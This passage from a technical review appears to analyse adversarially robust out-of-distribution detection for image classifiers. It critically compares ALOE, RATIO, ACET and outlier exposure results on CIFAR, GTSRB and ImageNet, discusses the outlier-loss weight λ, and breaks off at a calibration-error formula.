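Chen and colleagues report a 58.4% AUROC improvement on CIFAR-10 in their abstract. This is the percentage-point difference between ALOE+ODIN (92.69%) and OE+ODIN (34.29%), the older detector that performs best on clean images. In the paper's text, they attribute the 92.69% to ALOE itself, but their results table lists ALOE without ODIN at 91.26%, which makes the gain 57 points.

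The comparison is a fair test of the paper's question, whether existing detectors withstand the attack, but it is less informative about how much of the gain is specific to ALOE. OE+ODIN starts far below chance, so almost 16 of the 58 points gained only bring the score up to chance. Plain adversarial training, a standard method since 2017, already reaches 66.73%, and ALOE without ODIN adds about 25 points to that.

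A worst-case AUROC above 90% can also overstate robustness. ALOE+ODIN gives the best result in the table, but its FPR95 is still 41.59% under attack, compared with 4.48% on clean images. In the traffic-sign system, a threshold that accepts 95% of tampered stop signs would also accept about two in five tampered mailboxes.

Chen and colleagues also report the detection error, the average of the two error rates, at the threshold that minimizes it. For ALOE under attack it is 14.19%. At the threshold that accepts 95% of inliers it is about 29%, so rejecting more of the attacked inliers would roughly halve the error. For OE and the plain network, the best threshold under attack has an error of 50%, no better than accepting everything. In practice, an operator would have to choose the threshold in advance without knowing whether anyone will attack, and none of these measures covers that situation.

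The attack on ODIN targets the ordinary confidence score and ignores ODIN's temperature and pixel step. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and call the attack indirect, or "gray-box". An attacker who knew about ODIN could target its actual score and would probably do more harm. The rise from 91.26% to 92.69%, and the much larger drop in FPR95 that comes with it, may therefore partly reflect a weaker attack.

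ODIN's pixel step may also not help against a better attack, because it raises the score of any image. This undoes some of the attack on an inlier but strengthens the attack on an outlier. Stoica and colleagues found that ODIN and PRO, another detector that perturbs its inputs, can do worse under certain attacks than the plain scores they build on.

### What happens to the classifier

A detector like this is of little use if its network can no longer classify. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on clean images and under a ten-step PGD attack at 1/255 that tries to change the predicted class. The table gives both as percentages, with clean accuracy first.

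| Training | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 99.33 / 88.47 | 94.08 / 25.38 | 75.26 / 7.29 |
| OE | 99.38 / 83.99 | 94.59 / 28.94 | 74.45 / 7.84 |
| ADV | 99.23 / 97.13 | 92.97 / 84.81 | 70.58 / 54.58 |
| AOE | 98.82 / 94.14 | 93.35 / 78.60 | 72.56 / 52.96 |
| ALOE | 98.91 / 94.58 | 93.89 / 84.02 | 71.62 / 55.97 |

Compared with plain training, ALOE raises accuracy under attack from 25% to 84% on CIFAR-10 and from 7% to 56% on CIFAR-100. Its clean accuracy is 0.19 points lower on CIFAR-10, a difference that a second run could easily reverse, and 3.64 points lower on CIFAR-100.

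ALOE loses less clean accuracy than ADV on both CIFAR sets, even though it is also trained to give uncertain predictions on outliers. On GTSRB, ADV does slightly better on both measures. With one run each, the differences of about a point are only weak evidence that training on outliers might help with the inliers.

Accuracy under attack is a poor guide to out-of-distribution detection under attack. On CIFAR-10, ADV is slightly more accurate under attack than ALOE (84.81% versus 84.02%), but its worst-case AUROC is much lower (66.73% versus 91.26%).

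The ALOE detector rarely rejects images altered to make a classifier mislabel them. It shouldn't reject them, because they are still inliers, although some earlier work counted them as outliers. With a threshold that rejects 5% of ordinary inliers, the detector rejected 8.85% of the altered images on CIFAR-10 and 7.32% on CIFAR-100. The plain network rejected 0.06% of them on CIFAR-100, so the attack left almost none of the images with low confidence.

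These figures allow a rough estimate of how many attacked images are misclassified and still accepted by the detector. On CIFAR-10, ALOE misclassifies about 16% of attacked images. If the two tests used the same images, 7% of attacked images would be accepted with the wrong class in the best case, where every rejected image was a misclassified one. The corresponding figure for OE is 59%, and almost all of ALOE's improvement comes from the classifier.

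### Why are traffic signs easy and CIFAR-100 hard?

The following AUROC values are in percent. As before, the attack perturbs both inliers and outliers at 1/255.

| Method | GTSRB, clean | GTSRB, worst-case | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 98.45 | 73.27 | 71.89 | 2.39 |
| OE | 99.92 | 96.09 | 87.73 | 2.94 |
| OE+ODIN | 99.92 | 97.18 | 90.14 | 20.02 |
| ADV | 98.66 | 94.83 | 71.77 | 41.34 |
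| AOE | 99.86 | 98.35 | 84.57 | 53.80 |
| ALOE | 99.76 | 98.95 | 83.72 | 61.20 |
| ALOE+ODIN | 99.76 | 98.98 | 85.75 | 66.61 |

On GTSRB, ALOE has little room to improve worst-case AUROC, because OE, which trains with clean outliers, already reaches 96.09%. ALOE beats AOE by 0.6 points, too little to trust from one run. FPR95 differs more, falling from 25.85% for OE to 0.66% for ALOE, although AOE also reaches about 1.5%.

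On CIFAR-100 the methods rank in the same order as on CIFAR-10 but score much lower. ALOE reaches an AUROC of 61.20%, eleven points better than guessing, with a worst-case FPR95 of 92.01%. On iSUN its AUROC is 51.36%, practically chance. ALOE's AUROC on clean images is also four points lower than OE's. ODIN adds about five points, more than it does elsewhere, though the same doubt about the attack applies. The 46.59% improvement that Chen and colleagues report for CIFAR-100 is again a difference in points, from 20.02% to 66.61%.

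Chen and colleagues don't explain why the three sets differ so much, but their figures and some other work suggest several causes.

The most obvious explanation is that CIFAR-100 is harder to classify. With plain training, a classifier gets 99% of traffic signs right, 94% of CIFAR-10 images and 75% of CIFAR-100 images. The confidence score comes from the classifier, so a classifier that is often unsure about inliers gives them scores closer to those of outliers. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) supports this link for detection without attacks, reporting a strong correlation between a classifier's accuracy on the classes it knows and its ability to spot images of classes it doesn't know.

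With ALOE, at least 4% of GTSRB images, 10% of CIFAR-10 images and 16% of CIFAR-100 images remain exposed to an inlier attack that brings confidence to 0.50 or lower. These lower limits are the drops from clean to attacked accuracy, because a perturbation ball that contains both a right and a wrong prediction also contains a point with confidence of at most 0.50. They don't include images that are misclassified without an attack, which make up another 28% of CIFAR-100 images. Many of those probably have low confidence to start with.

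A second cause may be that the outliers look more like CIFAR-100 images than like traffic signs. Almost nothing in the outlier sets looks like a traffic sign, whereas CIFAR-100 covers a wide range of everyday things. Liang and colleagues measured the statistical distance between CIFAR-100 and several outlier sets, and found that detection tends to get harder as the distance decreases. Their cropped sets were further away than their shrunken ones. They attributed this to a crop showing only a local patch, while a shrunken image keeps the photograph's overall layout. ALOE's CIFAR-100 results fit this pattern, with a worst-case AUROC of 76.68% on cropped LSUN and 55.25% on shrunken LSUN.

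The auxiliary outliers could add to the problem. Both CIFAR sets are labelled subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images. Removing the CIFAR images leaves other photographs of the same kinds of things, and more of these are likely to belong to one of CIFAR-100's classes than to one of CIFAR-10's. ALOE would then train the network to be unsure about images that closely resemble its inliers, and to stay unsure in a ball around each one. This would be much less of a problem for traffic signs.

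Finally, the CIFAR-100 network is trained on only 500 images per class, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for the enlarged GTSRB. Chen and colleagues didn't vary the number of classes, the number of images or the source of the outliers separately, so it is unknown how much each contributes to the 38-point gap between GTSRB and CIFAR-100.

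## Why does RATIO gain on inliers by training on outliers?

Training on attacked outliers makes RATIO's networks better at classifying attacked inliers. The most likely reason is that it teaches them to ignore fragile image features that occur in photographs of every kind. ALOE showed no clear gain on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy under attack was about the same as with adversarial training on inliers alone. With larger perturbations on the same dataset, Augustin and colleagues found that RATIO beat adversarial training by 2.9 or 5.5 points, depending on the inlier radius.

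### Four datasets and a one-sided attack

The inliers came from SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Restricted ImageNet. Restricted ImageNet sorts part of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, into nine broad classes such as dog and frog. The auxiliary outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images for the first three datasets, and from the ImageNet classes left out of Restricted ImageNet for the fourth.

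For each dataset, Augustin and colleagues trained a plain network and others with outlier exposure (OE), ACET, adversarial training (AT) and RATIO. The number after a method's name is its inlier radius, so RATIO-0.25 allows perturbations of l2 length 0.25 on inliers. The outlier radius is 1. On Restricted ImageNet, where images are seven times as wide, all radii are seven times as large.

They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs little manual tuning. Three use the network's gradients, with 100 steps and five restarts each. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs and makes up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail.

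For detection they attacked only the outliers. They used Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, to raise the confidence on 1,024 images from each outlier set (300 for a set of classroom scenes) within a radius of 1. Attacking only the outliers was common. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) defines worst-case AUROC in the same way and lists several earlier papers that did so.

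RATIO's detector was therefore never tested against attacks on inliers, but its classification results give a hint of how it would do. RATIO-0.25's accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 93.5% to 70.5% under an attack of radius 0.5. By the argument used for ALOE, at least 23% of the test images have a point within that radius where the confidence is 0.50 or lower. How many of these the detector would reject depends on its threshold. ALOE's worst-case AUROC of 91% and RATIO's 84% can't be compared directly, because the evaluations differ in which inputs the attack perturbed, in the norm and radius, and in the test outliers.

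### The results on CIFAR-10

All values are percentages. Robust accuracy is measured on inliers attacked at l2 radius 0.5. Worst-case AUROC is measured on outliers attacked at l2 radius 1 and averaged over six outlier sets.

| Method | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean AUROC | Worst-case AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2 | 0.0 | 94.2 | 1.6 |
| OE | 96.4 | 0.0 | 96.5 | 8.7 |
| ACET | 94.1 | 52.3 | 94.7 | 81.9 |
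| AT-0.5 | 90.8 | 70.4 | 88.9 | 57.4 |
| RATIO-0.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 95.6 | 83.6 |
| RATIO-0.25 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 95.0 | 84.3 |

RATIO-0.25 matches the accuracy of AT-0.5 on attacked inliers, although its inlier radius is half as large, and its accuracy on clean images is 2.7 points higher. It also detects outliers better than AT-0.5, by 6 points without an attack and by 27 points with one. Its accuracy is 2.6 points lower than the plain network's.

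AT-0.5 is a fair baseline. A public network from Mądry's group, trained at the same radius, has the same clean accuracy and a robust accuracy one point lower. Augustin and colleagues also trained a network with TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training that explicitly balances accuracy against robustness. That network's robust accuracy was 71.0%, below that of RATIO-0.5.

An earlier paper, *Better the Devil you Know* (2019), describes adversarial training on CIFAR-10 together with a small set of outliers, which the network learned to put in an extra "background" class. With 5,000 ImageNet images as outliers, the success rate of attacked ImageNet images fell from 44.9% to 7.4%, and inlier performance changed little.

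### The gain depends on the dataset

The next table compares robust accuracy after training with and without outliers at the same inlier radius. Each cell gives the percentage for adversarial training first, then for RATIO. The test attack always has the larger of the two radii.

| Inliers | Smaller inlier radius | Larger inlier radius |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 63.18 → 65.02 | 68.58 → 68.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.02 → 70.49 | 70.42 → 73.27 |
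| CIFAR-100 | 37.26 → 42.41 | 43.23 → 45.55 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 36.72 → 42.97 | 47.66 → 49.22 |

RATIO leads in all eight comparisons, but some of the leads are tiny, and Augustin and colleagues report one figure per method with no spread over repeated runs. The Restricted ImageNet figures are all whole multiples of 1/512, so they probably come from 512 images, although the paper describes a test on the full set. If so, the 1.6-point lead at the larger radius is a difference of eight images.

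SVHN gains least. Augustin and colleagues think this is because little in Tiny Images resembles the structure of house numbers, so telling the two apart is easy and teaches the network little. ACET's clean accuracy fits this view, since it is higher than the plain network's on SVHN and lower on CIFAR-10. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) also describes SVHN as more clearly separated from Tiny Images than CIFAR-10 is. It reports that even after filtering, Tiny Images still contains pictures of CIFAR-10's classes.

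CIFAR-100 pays the most for its robustness.

| Method | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean AUROC | Worst-case AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 81.5 | 0.0 | 84.0 | 0.4 |
| OE | 81.4 | 0.0 | 91.9 | 14.6 |
| AT-0.5 | 70.6 | 43.2 | 75.6 | 29.9 |
| RATIO-0.5 | 69.2 | 45.6 | 87.0 | 55.5 |
| RATIO-0.25 | 74.4 | 42.4 | 86.9 | 54.5 |

RATIO-0.25 loses 7 points of accuracy on this dataset, compared with 2.6 on CIFAR-10. It is also 1.4 points less accurate than adversarial training at the same inlier radius, so training on outliers does lower accuracy on clean images here.

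Two of the six outlier sets are noise images, and they raise RATIO-0.25's average worst-case AUROC to 54.5%. It reaches 97.5% on one of them but averages 40.5%, below chance, over the four sets of photographs. Even without an attack, it averages 82.6% on those four sets, slightly under the plain network's 83.7%. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the noise images lowers the average much less, and RATIO-0.25 averages 79.2% on attacked photographs, against 53.6% for AT-0.5.

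Outliers that look like inliers may again be part of the problem. RATIO can also generate images that explain its decisions, and on CIFAR-100 these explanations failed mostly for the classes girl, woman, boy and man. Augustin and colleagues suspect this is because Tiny Images contains many images of people, and RATIO trains the network to be unsure around them.

### Is it the extra images?

Augustin and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, adversarial training on outliers stops spurious features, which affect the prediction but don't belong to any class, from changing the confidence, and this carries over to inliers. Second, the outliers enlarge the training set, which reduces overfitting. The inlier and outlier losses have different targets, but both reward a prediction that stays constant throughout a ball around the input.

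Adversarial training is prone to overfitting. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports that accuracy on attacked test images soon begins to fall while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. On CIFAR-10, the fall starts shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, and it disappears when 500,000 extra images with machine-assigned labels are added to the training set. However, those images depict CIFAR-10's own classes. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) hypothesizes that extra samples help when they come from the same distribution as the training set without duplicating it. Auxiliary outliers are deliberately drawn from a different distribution, so if they help, they must do so in some way other than providing more examples of the classes.

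The comparison with OE suggests that outliers need to be attacked to improve robust accuracy. OE trains on the same outliers without attacking them, and its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 0.0%. ACET attacks them and reaches 52.3%, even though it never trains on attacked inliers. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in a network that already trains on attacked inliers. Adding clean outliers lowered its accuracy under attack, and attacking those outliers recovered most of the loss.

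Hein and colleagues saw a weaker form of this effect when they introduced ACET, which used only noise as outliers. Their CIFAR-10 network still made mistakes on attacked inliers, but its mean confidence on them was 0.63, compared with 1.00 for the plain network. They did not expect this, because attacked inliers lie close to real images and the training outliers lie far away.

The way Augustin and colleagues chose their networks also limits how much of RATIO's gain overfitting can explain. They measured robust accuracy on the test set during training, using a 7-step PGD attack, and stopped early based on the results. This makes the final figures somewhat optimistic for every method selected this way. It also means that the AT networks avoided most of their late decline in robustness, so that decline can't explain RATIO's lead. Overfitting could still matter indirectly, because RATIO's robustness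 peaks at the end of training and so benefits from the last epochs, when the learning rate is lowest, while AT has to stop sooner.

The gains at different inlier radii don't fit overfitting well either. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) reports no robust overfitting when the training perturbations are small and marked overfitting when they are large, in both the l2 and l∞ norms. If the outliers mainly cured overfitting, they should help most at the larger inlier radius, but on all four datasets they help most at the smaller one. But the networks trained with the smaller radius are tested at twice that radius, so outlier balls of radius 1 may help them more simply by adding training on larger perturbations.

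### Independent evidence from a near-identical method

In *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2021) studied the same objective to get a better classifier, and did not measure detection. They call RATIO "practically identical" to the adversarial version of their method, out-of-distribution data augmented training (OAT).

Their theory studies spurious features in a small model, where a linear classifier has to separate two classes. One robust feature correlates strongly with the class, and many non-robust features correlate with it weakly. Outliers lack the robust feature but contain the non-robust ones, with strength η. The classifier initially relies on the non-robust features. It is then trained to assign each attacked outlier a probability of 0.5 for both classes.

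The attack pushes each non-robust feature a further distance a in the direction in which it already leans. In expectation, the gradient of the outlier loss is then about

- (η + a)/2 for the weight of each non-robust feature;
- a/2 for the weight of the robust feature, once that weight is positive.

Gradient descent subtracts these amounts, so every weight shrinks, but the non-robust ones shrink faster. With η = 1 and a = 0.5, the gradient is 0.75 for the non-robust weights and 0.25 for the robust one. The inlier loss is still necessary because it increases the robust feature's weight while the outlier loss shrinks it.

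The weak point of this explanation is its assumption that outliers and inliers share their non-robust features. Lee and colleagues base it on earlier work in which perturbations learned from paintings, cartoons or medical images fooled classifiers of ordinary photographs.

Unlike RATIO's experiments, those of Lee and colleagues control for batch size. On CIFAR-10, RATIO's batches hold twice as many images as those of its adversarial training baseline. Lee and colleagues kept the batch at 128 images and replaced half of the inliers with outliers, so the OAT network saw half as many inliers as its baseline over the same number of updates. The attacks are l∞ perturbations of about 8/255, and the values are percentages.

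| Inliers | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AT | 87.48 | 49.92 | 48.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | OAT | 86.63 | 56.77 | 49.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | AT | 61.37 | 24.66 | 22.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | OAT | 61.54 | 30.02 | 25.36 |
| Ten ImageNet classes | AT | 82.80 | 48.77 | 48.34 |
| Ten ImageNet classes | OAT | 81.91 | 59.03 | 53.83 |

The gain under AutoAttack is between a quarter and about half of the gain under PGD. On CIFAR-10 it falls from almost 7 points to 1.7. PGD therefore overstates the gain from training on outliers, and gains measured with PGD alone are suspect. Lee and colleagues think outliers contain few of the features that the stronger attacks exploit. RATIO's own gains were measured with AutoAttack, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

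Outliers with no visible relation to the inliers also help a little. For CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues used house numbers, pictures of characters from *The Simpsons* and photographs of fashion products as outliers. Against a 20-step PGD attack, these three sets added 2.9 to 3.5 points, while Tiny Images added 7.0. Against an attack that uses the logit margin, the three sets added 0.6 to 1.1 points, and Tiny Images added 1.5. These results support both the idea of shared features and Augustin and colleagues' view that distant outliers help less.

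Overfitting still plays some role in these results. In training without attacks, using Tiny Images as outliers raised average CIFAR-10 accuracy over five runs from 65.4% to 72.5% with 2,500 labelled images, and from 94.5% to 95.2% with all 50,000. Outliers helped most when labelled data were scarce, as one would expect if they reduce overfitting.

A related experiment suggests how images without useful labels can have this effect. *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise* (2021) gave random class labels to a large set of outliers and added them to CIFAR-10 training. When some of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the outliers improved accuracy because the network was slower to memorise the wrong labels. Extra images of CIFAR-10's own classes with random labels did harm throughout. These networks trained without attacks, so the result is only an analogy for RATIO,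 but it is another reason to keep inlier classes out of the auxiliary set.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*. They proved that, in some settings, unlabelled data from a shifted domain improve robustness more than unlabelled data from the original domain. They also measured substantial gains in robustness to l∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

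The evidence favours shared fragile features as the main cause and reduced overfitting as a smaller one. An experiment that varied the number of outliers and the strength of the attack on them separately would give clearer evidence, but neither group ran one.

### What attacking inliers does for the outliers

Adversarial training on inliers also seems to improve robustness on outliers. ACET, which trains adversarially only on outliers, has a worst-case AUROC of 81.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.6% and 84.3% for the two RATIO networks. However, ACET used a ResNet18 trained for 100 epochs, while RATIO used the larger ResNet50 trained for 220 epochs, which could easily account for the difference of about two points.

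The SVHN comparison is fairer because every method used a ResNet18 and the same schedule. RATIO leads by 97.5% to 96.0%, but the whole difference comes from one outlier set, smoothed noise. On the other five, the two methods are within 0.1 points.

The best evidence is from Restricted ImageNet, where ACET and RATIO both used a ResNet50. Averaged over the five outlier sets, the worst-case AUROC is 91.5% for ACET and about 94% for both RATIO networks. (The detailed worst-case results are labelled with the names of the CIFAR outlier sets, apparently by mistake, but this doesn't affect the average.) *Generative Robust Classification* (2022) reports a similar effect in a network that learns to recognise a single class. Adding adversarial training on inliers to adversarial training on outliers improved the network's results under attack but worsened them on clean images.

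Attacking inliers also made training more reliable. ACET on its own worked well in gentler settings. When Hein and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 with noise as outliers, it lost no accuracy and separated inliers from attacked noise with an AUROC of 99.9%, compared with 3.5% for a plain network. But it was no better than the plain network at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of about 85%. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) found that Tiny Images made better training outliers than noise for ordinary detection. Bitterwolf and colleagues then trained ACET on CIFAR-10 with Tiny Images at an l∞ radius of 0.01. With only outliers attacked, its worst-case AUROC was 88.0% against SVHN and 74.5% against CIFAR-100, compared with 3.7% and 11.0% for OE.

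Augustin and colleagues used the same outliers with an l2 ball of radius 1, which contains Bitterwolf and colleagues' entire ball. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet50, training was unstable. PGD with 20 steps often failed to find the confident points, so the network gradually became less robust, and using 40 steps did not fix this. Training repeatedly ended with a mean confidence near 0.1 on CIFAR-10's own test images, which is the uniform prediction meant for outliers. The smaller ResNet18 did not have this problem on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, training failed for both networks under every attack schedule and data augmentation they tried, so the CIFAR-100 results have no ACET row.

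RATIO had none of these difficulties, with the same outlier loss and the same ResNet50. Augustin and colleagues say only that attacking inliers seems to stabilise training. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a weakness of attacks on outliers that may explain part of this. Around an outlier, every unit in a layer can be off at once, which makes the gradient exactly zero. PGD then stays at its starting point, where confidence is low, and the weight update corrects nothing. A working classifier is rarely flat throughout the ball around an inlier, so PGD usually has a gradient to follow there. If attacks on inliers keep finding fragile features and training keeps removing them, fewer confident points may be left for the attack on outliers to miss. No experiment has tested this explanation.

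A zero gradient can distort the evaluation as well as the training. Bitterwolf and colleagues attacked each outlier with 500 steps of Auto-PGD from several starting points and also tried perturbations built on other networks. Without these additions, they would have greatly overestimated the robustness of some methods. Augustin and colleagues tested detection with 100 steps of Auto-PGD and five restarts, so the worst-case AUROCs of ACET and RATIO may be too high.

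## How much weight should the outlier loss get?

For networks trained on unattacked images, an outlier weight λ of about 1 is a safe choice, and the exact value matters much less on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100. Neither the ALOE paper nor the RATIO paper reports a sweep over λ, so it is unclear how far this advice carries over to the joint objective, where PGD attacks both inliers and outliers.

Chen and colleagues fixed λ at 0.5 for OE, AOE and ALOE, and varied only the perturbation radius. Augustin and colleagues don't give a value, but they interpret λ as the ratio of outliers to inliers at test time. In their appendix, they describe the training data as an equal mix of the two, which implies λ = 1.

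### What an ideal network would predict

Without attacks, it is possible to work out exactly what λ does to a network that minimises its loss perfectly. Let p_in(x) be the density of inliers at the image x, which is high where inliers are common, and let p_out(x) be the density of auxiliary outliers there. Let p(k|x) be the probability that an inlier that looks like x belongs to class k. The contribution of x to the expected loss of outlier exposure is then

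−Σₖ [ p_in(x)·p(k|x) + λ·p_out(x)/K ] · log Fₖ(x)

The network controls only the probabilities Fₖ(x), which must sum to 1. The brackets are fixed positive numbers, and a sum of this kind is smallest when the probabilities are proportional to them. The brackets add up to p_in(x) + λ·p_out(x), so the ideal prediction is

Fₖ(x) = [ p_in(x)·p(k|x) + λ·p_out(x)/K ] / [ p_in(x) + λ·p_out(x) ]

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), a group that includes all three RATIO authors, prove this result in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*. To simplify the formula, let q(x) = p_in(x) / [p_in(x) + λ·p_out(x)], the probability that x is an inlier when outliers are λ times as common as inliers. Then Fₖ(x) = q(x)·p(k|x) + (1 − q(x))/K, a blend of the true class probabilities and the uniform prediction.

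The same formula shows why λ can be read as a ratio of outliers to inliers. Training the network towards the uniform prediction on an outlier has the same expected loss as training it on that outlier with a random class label. An ideal network therefore predicts labels as if images came from a collection with λ randomly labelled outliers for every inlier.

Suppose there are ten classes, the inlier and outlier densities at x are equal, and an inlier at x could belong to only one class. At λ = 1, the confidence is (1 + 0.1)/2, or 0.55. At λ = 0.5, it is (1 + 0.05)/1.5, or 0.70. The next table covers images where the inlier density is ten times or one tenth the outlier density.

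| Inlier density ÷ outlier density | Confidence at λ = 0.5 | Confidence at λ = 1 | Confidence at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

Raising λ lowers every confidence but keeps the three images in the same order. All images whose label is certain keep their order, because their confidence is (r + λ/K)/(r + λ), where r is the ratio of the densities, and this expression increases with r for any positive λ. AUROC and FPR95 would therefore not change.

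Changing λ changes which images a fixed threshold accepts. With ten classes, a threshold of 0.50 accepts images with r above 0.4 if λ = 0.5, above 0.8 if λ = 1, and above 1.6 if λ = 2. Retraining with a larger λ therefore makes the detector stricter if the threshold stays the same, but resetting the threshold to accept 95% of inliers restores the old detector.

### When the label is uncertain, λ changes the order

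Many inliers don't have a certain label. A blurred photograph could be a cat or a dog and still be a perfectly ordinary CIFAR-10 image. If m(x) is the largest of the true class probabilities, the ideal confidence is

S(x) = 1/K + q(x)·(m(x) − 1/K)

This score multiplies the probability that x is an inlier by the certainty about its class. λ affects only q(x), so it changes how the two trade off.

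Suppose one image has equal inlier and outlier densities and a label that is certain. Another has an inlier density ten times its outlier density, but its best class has a probability of only 0.6. The second is much more likely to be an inlier. At λ = 0.5 the first scores 0.70 and the second 0.58, so the detector ranks them in the wrong order. At λ = 1 they nearly tie at 0.55. At λ = 2 the first scores 0.40 and the second 0.52, which is the correct order. As λ approaches zero, q(x) approaches 1 wherever the inlier density is above zero, and the score becomes the probability of the best class. The score still depends on class certainty when λ is very large, because the ranking then follows r·(m − 1/K).

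Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a case where no value of λ helps. A classifier has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the best prediction for a photograph of that side is uniform. If the auxiliary outliers are poker chips, the best prediction for them is also uniform. The detector gives both the score 1/K, although a coin and a poker chip are easy to tell apart. If the network had instead learned an extra class for outliers, that class's probability would have separated them.

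The class certainty can also be useful, though. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained networks with such an extra class, then scored the same networks with an estimate of q(x) alone and with the combined score that outlier exposure uses implicitly. These are average FPR95 values in percent over five training runs, without attacks.

| Inliers | Test outliers | q alone | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
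| CIFAR-10 | mean of seven sets | 19.18 | 15.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 73.03 | 55.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 3.86 | 8.69 |
| CIFAR-100 | mean of six sets | 31.12 | 35.64 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 93.85 | 83.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 11.88 | 40.33 |

The combined score does better when the outliers resemble the inliers, as with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and worse on house numbers. A likely reason is that training on the auxiliary outliers does little to help the network separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, but its class predictions are still uncertain for photographs of unfamiliar animals.

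### What a sweep over λ shows without attacks

Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained outlier exposure with five values of λ, using OpenImages photographs as auxiliary outliers in place of the withdrawn Tiny Images dataset. The table gives FPR95 in percent. The means leave out OpenImages because the networks trained on images from it.

| λ | CIFAR-10, mean | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 against OpenImages | CIFAR-100, mean | CIFAR-100 against SVHN | CIFAR-100 against smoothed noise |
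|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.34 | 48.37 | 12.60 | 52.35 | 70.29 | 56.15 |
| 0.25 | 16.17 | 51.77 | 7.74 | 46.40 | 60.70 | 48.89 |
| 0.5 | 15.98 | 53.06 | 4.85 | 36.43 | 53.12 | 4.62 |
| 1 | 15.20 | 54.05 | 3.46 | 35.03 | 47.36 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 15.98 | 55.99 | 1.67 | 33.25 | 37.04 | 1.70 |

With CIFAR-10 as inliers, changing λ barely affects the mean AUROC, which stays between 97.15% and 97.49%. The individual columns change more. A larger λ makes the detector better at rejecting new images from the outlier collection it trained on and worse at rejecting CIFAR-100. Both trends fit the formula, since a small λ leaves more of the ranking to class certainty, which helps against outliers similar to the inliers.

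With CIFAR-100 as inliers, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 lowers the mean FPR95 by 17 points, far more than the standard deviation of 0.8 points between training runs at λ = 1. Most of the improvement is on house numbers and noise. With CIFAR-10 as outliers, FPR95 stays between 82% and 85% throughout.

The ideal prediction doesn't explain the noise result. CIFAR-100 and OpenImages contain almost no smoothed noise, so both densities are close to zero there and the formula doesn't determine their ratio. The network's output on noise depends on how it extrapolates, and a stronger outlier loss apparently makes that output less confident.

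Limited capacity and training time cause other departures. The derivation treats the prediction at every image as a separate choice, but a real network uses the same weights for all images. A change that lowers confidence on outliers can also lower it on inliers, and λ then sets the tradeoff between the two losses. Bitterwolf and colleagues caution that a network may approach the ideal prediction infinitely slowly.

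Accuracy hardly depends on λ in this sweep. It stays between 95.1% and 95.4% on CIFAR-10 and between 76.9% and 77.3% on CIFAR-100, so λ doesn't need to be small to preserve accuracy. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend λ = 1 as a default. With ALOE's value of 0.5, outlier exposure's mean FPR95 is about 1.5 points worse on CIFAR-100, and the difference is smaller on CIFAR-10.

### The weight is not the mix of the batch

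These values of λ carry over to another training program only if it combines the losses in the same way. Bitterwolf and colleagues average the inlier losses and the outlier losses separately, over 128 inliers and 256 outliers, so the two averages count equally at λ = 1. In a program that sums the losses instead, the same λ would give the outliers twice the weight. ALOE's recipe doesn't specify whether to average or sum, so its relative weight is either 0.5 or 1. Outlier exposure works well at both, so the ambiguity probably matters less than it seems.

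Putting more outliers in a batch exposes the network to a greater variety of images and makes each estimate of the outlier loss less noisy. It also requires more gradient passes. Raising λ requires no extra computation, but it adds no variety and amplifies the noise in the estimate along with the signal.

The relative weight of the outlier loss can change even when λ stays fixed. When training RATIO on Restricted ImageNet, Augustin and colleagues saw an unexpected drop in accuracy on clean images, so they added a loss on clean inliers. Each batch then held 128 clean inliers, 128 attacked inliers and 128 attacked outliers. The paper doesn't specify how the three average losses are weighted, but if they count equally, the outliers get half the weight of the inliers instead of the same weight.

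### Why joint training makes a network underconfident

The ideal confidence of 0.55 in the ten-class example would be correct if half of all images with that appearance were outliers with random labels. On a test set of only inliers, the predicted class would always be right, so a confidence of 0.55 would be far too low.

The usual measure of such a mismatch is the expected calibration error. It sorts the test images by confidence into M bins of equal width and compares the share of correct predictions in each bin with the mean confidence there:

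ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/n) · |accuracy(Bₘ) − mean confidence(Bₘ)|

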